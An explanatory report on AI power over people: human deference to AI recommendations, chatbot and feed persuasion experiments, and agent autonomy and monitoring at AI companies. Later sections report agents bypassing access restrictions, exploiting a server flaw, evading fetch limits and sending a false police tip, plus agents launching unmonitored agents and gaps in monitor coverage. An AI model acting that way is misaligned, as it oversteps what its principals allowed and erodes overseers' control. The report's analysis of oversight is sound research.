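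Some experiments probably exaggerate how much professionals defer to AI at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The four studies that found no such evidence all used experts on tasks that suited their work. But the radiologists were experts too, so expertise protects only partly against the bias.

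People also reject good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement and little on AI advice. Aversion can be just as harmful as over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

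### What happens at work

Studies of real decisions are less alarming than most of the experiments. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, finds that judges often override the scores and that there is no good evidence of over-reliance. One study it covers, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that the recommendations lost influence over time.

The research covers only a few tools, mostly in the United States. Judges are also unusual reviewers because they hear from the defendant's side and independent judgement is central to their profession. A claims clerk with a daily quota may behave differently.

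The best field evidence from outside the courts comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in an American county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate, usually spending only minutes on each. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being taken into foster care within two years. The workers had full discretion, and they consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions when it was available.

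Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, the teams did not have to search through the family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

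The tool therefore had a considerable effect on children even though it seldom changed social workers' minds. Its override and agreement rates would not have shown this effect. In Lukes's terms, its power was closer to setting the agenda than to deciding, because it influenced which facts the teams discussed.

### Sign-off in seconds

In two well-known cases, reviews were so short that the reviewer could hardly have learned anything. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a program called PXDX at the American health insurer Cigna. It compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged any mismatch. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

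Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was simple sorting software that matched codes, involved no AI, and was meant to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It added that the review happened after treatment, so no patient went without care. That is a fair point, but a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still face a bill.

If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' records. In practice, the list of acceptable treatments determined the outcomes, so the real authority belonged to the people at Cigna who wrote it. The figure does not show how many decisions were wrong, because it is unknown how many refusals a careful doctor would have reversed.

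The second case concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. +972 Magazine (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war the military treated Lavender's results like human decisions. According to the report, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects and had a known error rate of about 10%. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, and said that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" (Longreads (2024) reproduces the passage).

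The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues also think the initial reports of decisions taken in seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

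The two accounts differ on what humans decided. If analysts examined each target independently, they could have caught individual mistakes. If commanders mainly set a confidence level, they decided how many mistakes to tolerate, much as a bank does when it sets a cutoff for credit scores. The system's ratings would then have determined which people were above that level.

### What a reviewer needs

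Reviewers need time, but there is surprisingly little evidence on how much extra time helps. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure. This comparison covers few cases and has no formal statistical test. Extra time also does little for a reviewer who can see only the AI's recommendation.

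The evidence for independent information is stronger. *Man and machine* describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who could override a risk score. Some did better than the score, apparently by making good use of facts it left out, such as aggravating circumstances in the alleged offence. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. Extra information therefore helps only reviewers who can tell which parts of it matter. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial also knew what the caller had just reported, which the score did not take into account.

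An AI's explanation of its recommendation is a poor substitute for separate information, because it comes from the same system. *From model failure to system harm* describes a trial with 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations using marked-up images did not significantly reduce this loss. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. For example, an explanation that cites a specific page of a medical file is useful because the reviewer can check that page.

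The same research found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. This takes longer, because the reviewer does the work the system was supposed to save. But it also lets the organisation count the files that the reviewer alone would have decided differently, which is the figure missing from the worked example.

Warnings about particular recommendations can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it seriously wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. However, the lights were based on the average rating of three other AI models, so the physicians were partly relying on other AI systems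 to resist ChatGPT's influence.

A reviewer must also be able to refuse, and formal permission is not enough if refusing could damage her career. UnitedHealth's staff allegedly took that risk when they departed from nH Predict's projections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career, even where her employer measures how many cases staff complete. This is sensible, but there is little direct evidence on how much difference it makes. In the social workers' trial, every team was completely free to disregard the score, so the results cannot isolate the effect of that freedom. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

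Employers can test their own reviewers in the meantime. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine, and record how many the staff catch. An insurer or benefits agency could similarly plant files with recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many its reviewers overrule.

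## How far do AI systems shape what people believe and choose?

AI systems also influence people who have not delegated a decision to them. Unlike a caseworker reading an AI system's recommendation, these people may not know that there is a decision to make. A chatbot can argue for a political position, a ranking algorithm can determine which posts somebody sees, and an assistant can advise a user who asks for help. In Lukes's terms, this is power over the agenda and over what people want. Randomised experiments have measured some of this influence.

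### Persuasion in paid experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest chatbot experiments of that year. The researchers paid 76,977 adults in the UK to talk to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the statement. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

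The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement about 12 points above the control group's level. This means the average answer rose from, say, 45 to 57, not that 12 people in 100 changed sides. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But supplying more facts made the models less accurate. A separate AI model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the instructions called for facts and 78% under other instructions.

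A model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself did not seem to help. David Rand, one of the researchers, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

Views of famous politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points towards him. About a third of the effect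 remained after a month. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although all the chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts.

Lin's team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, and opponents of a candidate moved by about ten points. According to Rand, cited in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, said they had changed how they intended to vote. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have put some on their guard and led others to report the shift they thought the researchers wanted.

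*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of information it can deliver, and may not carry over to spoken conversation.

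The same study has the best evidence on how long the effects last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

People can change their opinions without acting on them, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

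The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI had power over these supporters by Dahl's test, because many would not otherwise have signed. But it converted few opponents, and signing a petition takes very little effort.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

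All these participants had agreed to a conversation. Outside an experiment, a chatbot has to either wait for the user to raise a subject or bring it up unprompted and risk attracting attention. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, and news outlets soon reported it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion. They built a chatbot platform that 3,160 American voters used for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot for the next eight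 weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

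Lack of opportunity explains some of the gap. The modified chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. But the estimated effect on people who received the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is also much less persuasive than a debate, and the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a hidden attempt, compared with 212 in an open one.

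The comparison also favors the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of participants had a conversation with an opening for the subject within a day of that survey. Among them, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn that these people may differ from the rest, so the figure is only suggestive, but the fading of the hidden arguments' effect probably explains part of the gap.

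Users of the modified chatbot were slightly more likely to rate it as biased and less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other users. The hidden instruction was deliberately restrained and covered only one issue. A company that trained its model to persuade might influence users more, but with a greater risk of discovery.

### What a feed shows

The algorithm that ranks posts in a social media feed determines much of what people see whenever they open the app. This gives it far more opportunities to influence them than a chatbot that has to wait for them to raise a subject.

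*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that re-ranked real feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more to others'. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

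People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, so most of this influence went unnoticed. The researchers equate these changes with three or more years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but that comparison makes a two-degree shift sound larger than it is. They measured the shift only just after the week ended, so it may have faded quickly.

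Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own ranking of posts in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 Americans completed the experiment.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance and feelings about the other party did not change.

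Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists and far fewer by news organisations, and some people responded by following the activists. These users would still see the activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. A user can therefore turn the algorithm off in seconds without undoing its effect, so being able to cut off a system's access does not mean that its influence can be reversed.

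This may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The participants had already been using the algorithm, so the experiments measured the effect of removing it. Removing the algorithm from users' feeds on X had no effect either.

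There are other possible explanations. The platforms differ in content and ownership, and X is unusually political. Only about a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and people who make that choice may respond differently to an algorithm. The Meta researchers also found no effect on political attitudes when they showed people less from like-minded sources. The evidence from X shows that a feed can change some political opinions, but the same may not be true of every platform.

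### Advice

People who ask an AI system for advice invite its influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Anthropic. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

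A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to delegate value judgements or actions to an AI system. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her boyfriend. The assistant has heard only her side but tells her that he is a narcissist, which may distort her beliefs. She then delegates a value judgement by asking whether it would be right to leave him and accepting the answer, and an action by sending him a message that the assistant wrote.

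The researchers used another version of Claude to rate each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for delegated value judgements and for delegated actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. These ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human rater's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

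The assistant distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing too readily with the user, and much less often by inventing facts. In the worst cases, it confirmed people's beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Users usually brought the belief with them and came back for more confirmation, whereas in the persuasion experiments the chatbot argued for a position the researchers had chosen.

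A conversation with an AI system can have the potential to harm a user without harming them. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This could harm the patient, but usually doesn't. Actual harm is hard to measure from a transcript, which seldom shows what a user really values or what happened after the conversation.

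The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of harm from distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and from actions in 0.018%. The true rates could easily be higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant. The study has no comparison group, so the researchers could not apply Dahl's test. Someone who believes his family is spying on him might have found just as much encouragement in an online forum.

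Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They did so before they could know how the advice would turn out, so the ratings are weak evidence that the advice was good. Developers who train models on user ratings may therefore reward the behaviour that puts users at risk. Sharma and colleagues connect their findings with gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over society as AI systems take over more of its work.

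### Multiplying by a billion

A small average effect can look enormous when multiplied by the number of people who use AI. Suppose the owner of a chatbot with a billion users adds the hidden instruction that Velez and colleagues tested. The estimated change of 1 percentage point would amount to 10 million people, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Multiplying that interval by a billion users gives a range from 16 million people moved in the wrong direction to 37 million moved in the intended one.

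Applying the 21-point effect of an open conversation to everyone would give 210 million people. That figure is even more misleading, because most users would never have such a conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%.

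The table applies the 0.51% figure to a billion users who each have ten conversations in a week. It generously assumes that every conversation about elections comes from a different person and that the chatbot argues openly in all of them.

| Step | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the open conversation's effect to everyone | 21% of 1 billion | 210 million |
| Count only people who raise elections | 0.51% of 10 billion conversations | 51 million |
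| Apply the effect to them | 21% of 51 million | about 11 million |
| Allow for five to ten months of fading | about 15% remains | about 1.6 million |

The steps combine results from different experiments, so the last figure is not a forecast. A campaign longer than a week would reach more people. But people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in it than most, and their opinions tend to be harder to change.

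The calculation also leaves out competing messages. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots for both candidates changed people's views, so rival campaigns with similar chatbots could largely cancel each other out if they reached equal numbers of voters. A single popular chatbot or feed that leans the same way with all its users is more worrying, because its effects add up.

Even a small shift in one direction can decide a vote, but only a very close one. If a third of voters used a chatbot that raised their support for a ballot proposal by 1 percentage point, the margin between the two sides would change by about two-thirds of a point. This change would be hard to detect afterwards.

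With personal advice, an average can hide severe effects on a few people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. The number of people affected would be smaller if some of them returned every day. Self-selection probably makes the problem worse, because users in distress may be especially likely to seek such conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the researchers found both disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm more often when users were more vulnerable.

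## How much authority do AI agents have at work and inside AI companies?

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Unlike a model that scores benefit claims for someone else to act on, an agent takes the actions itself. A customer-service agent might look up an order, check the refund policy, pay the refund and write to the customer. Its authority depends on how many of those steps the business lets it take alone, and on whether anyone checks them afterwards.

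### Agents in ordinary use

Some of the best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface it sells to other companies so that their software can use Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message. Claude classified each call by its subject, its risk and how much control humans appeared to have.

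About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

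On these figures, most agents have little unsupervised power over anyone. But "involved in some way" is a broad category, and a person counted in it may not have checked the particular action. The 0.8% of calls that are irreversible could also affect a much larger share of jobs. If the average job took 25 calls and each irreversible call belonged to a different job, one job in five would include a step that nobody could undo.

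Counting calls also gives long jobs more weight. An agent that makes 500 code edits counts for far more than one that pays a refund in three steps. The figures therefore show how much agents do, not what a typical agent does. Claude's classifications may also be wrong in either direction. A customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and some of the most alarming calls, such as apparent thefts of data, were probably security tests.

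People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so people supervise individual steps least on the tasks where the agent has the most choices to make.

The same study followed complete sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, the user must approve each action. New users switched to automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting when needed.

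That is plausible, but an interruption rate, like an override rate, leaves out the mistakes that users missed. The reasons for interrupting were also mostly routine. Users were supplying technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that people were gradually trusting the agent with more and that it could already have handled more than they gave it.

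The data ends in early 2026, and both the agents and their use have grown since. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Who does the work inside AI companies?

AI companies use their own agents heavily, often including unreleased models. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide what a company can hand over to its agents into work, the review of that work, and decisions. Their employer, Apollo Research, tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the report argues for government disclosure rules. Most of its figures come from the companies' own publications.

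AI agents do much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. These figures measure output and are weak evidence of authority, because agents can do most of the work without deciding what it should be.

A scale from the research group Epoch AI comes closer to measuring authority. It has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and combine the pieces. At the next level, "AI leads", an agent does most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the result.

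Suppose a researcher wants a training program to use less memory. If the AI collaborates, she chooses the technique and asks it to write parts of the code. If the AI leads, she asks it to reduce memory use, and it chooses a technique, writes the code, tests it and reports the result.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to the company's research and development. The share that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or above, so at least 64% was still under close human direction. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) notes that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

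The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate. A rise of this size in six months is harder to attribute to rating error, provided the method stayed the same. The 26% is also an average, so people may still be involved in every project if it is spread evenly, but agents may already lead every task in some lines of research if it is concentrated. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report any such lines of research separately.

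### One transcript in a million

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. According to Reuters, automated checks screened every action before the agents could carry it out. The checks screened more than a billion actions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Each agent averaged about one action every 80 seconds, day and night, so no human workforce could have approved them all.

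Other automated monitors read the transcripts, which record what each agent did, and flag those that look harmful. People then read a small selection of the flagged ones. Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues calculate it from two figures that it has published. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand.

| | If monitors flag 2 in 1,000 | If monitors flag 1 in 1,000 |
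|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts per week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All transcripts per week | 50 million | 100 million |
| Transcripts people read per week | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of flagged transcripts that people read | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of all transcripts that people read | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |

The report's headline claim is that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. By the report's own calculations, the share at Anthropic is at most 0.0001%. The headline figure is higher because it also covers OpenAI, whose monitors sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions to a person.

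The numbers in the table count only dedicated safety review. Engineers may well also read the code they asked for before using it, but AI companies have admitted that their teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, for the same reasons that a busy caseworker accepts a recommendation.

### What automated monitoring replaces

Reading one in a million transcripts would be of little use if people chose them at random. Suppose 20 of the week's 50 million transcripts contain a serious problem. If people read 50 at random, the chance of finding even one of the 20 is about one in 50,000. If the monitors instead flag 90% of the serious cases, and automated filtering then passes 80% of those to a person, about 14 of the 20 reach someone who can act.

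Automated monitoring, which can read everything quickly, therefore replaces the search. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

In the invented example, though, the result depends almost entirely on the 90% and the 80%. The human readers never see six serious cases, and they cannot check either number from the transcripts they receive. If the monitor is a model similar to the agent, it may miss the agent's mistakes. The checks that block actions stop only what somebody has defined as risky, and they usually block a single action, so the agent can then try another route.

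Monitoring coverage also has gaps. Anthropic's figures apply to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI describes monitoring in most but not all settings. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of agents that launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring.

A monitor also can't replace human judgement about what a flag means and what the company should do about it. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed a person's attention, clearing them at 50 a week would take almost two years. A company in an emergency would assign more people, but few employees know how to read these transcripts well, and the agents would keep working in the meantime.

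Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting bad behaviour in records of real agents' work and counting what the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind the monitors. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The omission is surprising, since the same planted cases would also work for testing reviewers.

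### Who makes the decisions?

Companies have handed decisions over to AI less than any other part of their work. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff and safety committees make the major decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model.

The rise to 26% in the Handoff report shows that agents increasingly choose how to do a task, but it doesn't show that they choose which models the public gets. The report's summary, however, presents this rise as companies increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. That doesn't follow from the definition of "AI leads", under which people approve the results, and the body of the report contradicts it.

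But the boundary between the two is not fixed. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was to set the direction. Someone who picks a research question but none of the experiments gives up many smaller decisions, which can determine the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, but that the company has not reached that point.

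An outside evaluation supports this more modest reading. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and interviews with staff. According to a summary on the website Globaia, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The gain came mainly from agents helping researchers. Agents could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by themselves.

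Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

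Human approval of a decision can also be nominal. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant had an AI agent with secret instructions to favour a particular option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. This figure overstates the agents' influence, because some participants would have chosen the same option without advice. If half would have done so, the agents raised the probability of that choice by 36 percentage points, which is a power of 0.36 in Dahl's terms. That would still be a large effect on people who believed they were deciding for themselves.

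The Handoff report proposes two disclosures, which would show more about what agents can decide than the share of code they write or tasks they do. The first is how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone, because computing power limits what any researcher at these companies can try. The second is a list of the decisions that a company will always reserve for people, together with any cases in which an agent made one of them anyway.

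### Actions that nobody chose

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the cases so far, the principal at least wanted the kind of result the agent produced. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed agent actions that neither the company nor its staff had wanted.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. In others it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

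In most cases, an agent had met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. An agent can do this without having any aim beyond its assigned task. A person with a deadline might also climb through an open window if the door were locked. But the agents' instructions did not cover these workarounds, and nobody at the company had decided to allow them.

One case is harder to explain as excessive diligence. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a homicide tip to a local police department through a website, claiming to recall someone in the area who matched the description. The model cannot have seen anyone, and it left the name and contact fields blank.

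Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. This is the company's own judgement and covers only the cases found so far. Still, Anthropic informed the agencies involved and briefed the White House, which would have been risky if its account were seriously misleading. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also withdrew live web access from its internal evaluations. This prevents a repetition in those tests, but it can't retract forms that agents have already sent.

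The agent sent the police a false tip that no one at Anthropic had chosen to send. The effect was tiny, but the agent chose the action itself, whereas Robodebt's demands followed from a rule that officials had chosen.

### Two standards of supervision

The 73% of tool calls with a human involved and the one transcript in a million measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that ordinary businesses supervise their agents far better than Anthropic does. Much of Anthropic's internal use would also count as supervised by the first, looser standard, since its staff direct or approve most of the work. The second standard is stricter, and a shop with a refund agent probably has no safety reviewer to meet it.

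The more important difference is what the agents work on. A refund agent's mistake affects a customer, who can complain, whereas a mistake by an agent that writes the tests for a new model can affect everyone who later uses that model. A fault in a test may also stay hidden because the test was supposed to find faults. Pistillo and colleagues fear that an agent with aims its developers did not intend could pass them on to its successors in this way. This prediction depends on several safeguards failing together, but an ordinary error could spread by the same route.

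AI companies also have a stronger reason than most to remove people from the process. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human review, and agents then cut the other 90 hours to 9. Halving the review time would now shorten the project by 26% (5 of 19 hours), compared with 5% before. At Anthropic, Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

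As AI agents improve, companies have more reason to remove the remaining human steps, and a company that keeps them may fall behind one that does not. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering requiring human review and approval of certain decisions as agents take on more of its research. It has not yet said which decisions.

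## How can AI agents handle money, make contracts and hold office without being persons?

An AI agent that issues refunds spends its employer's money, and one that orders supplies commits its employer to paying for them. The agent cannot own money or be a party to a contract, so the law attributes its acts to whoever uses it. This approach is older than modern AI and works well for ordinary purchases.

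### Contracts that nobody read

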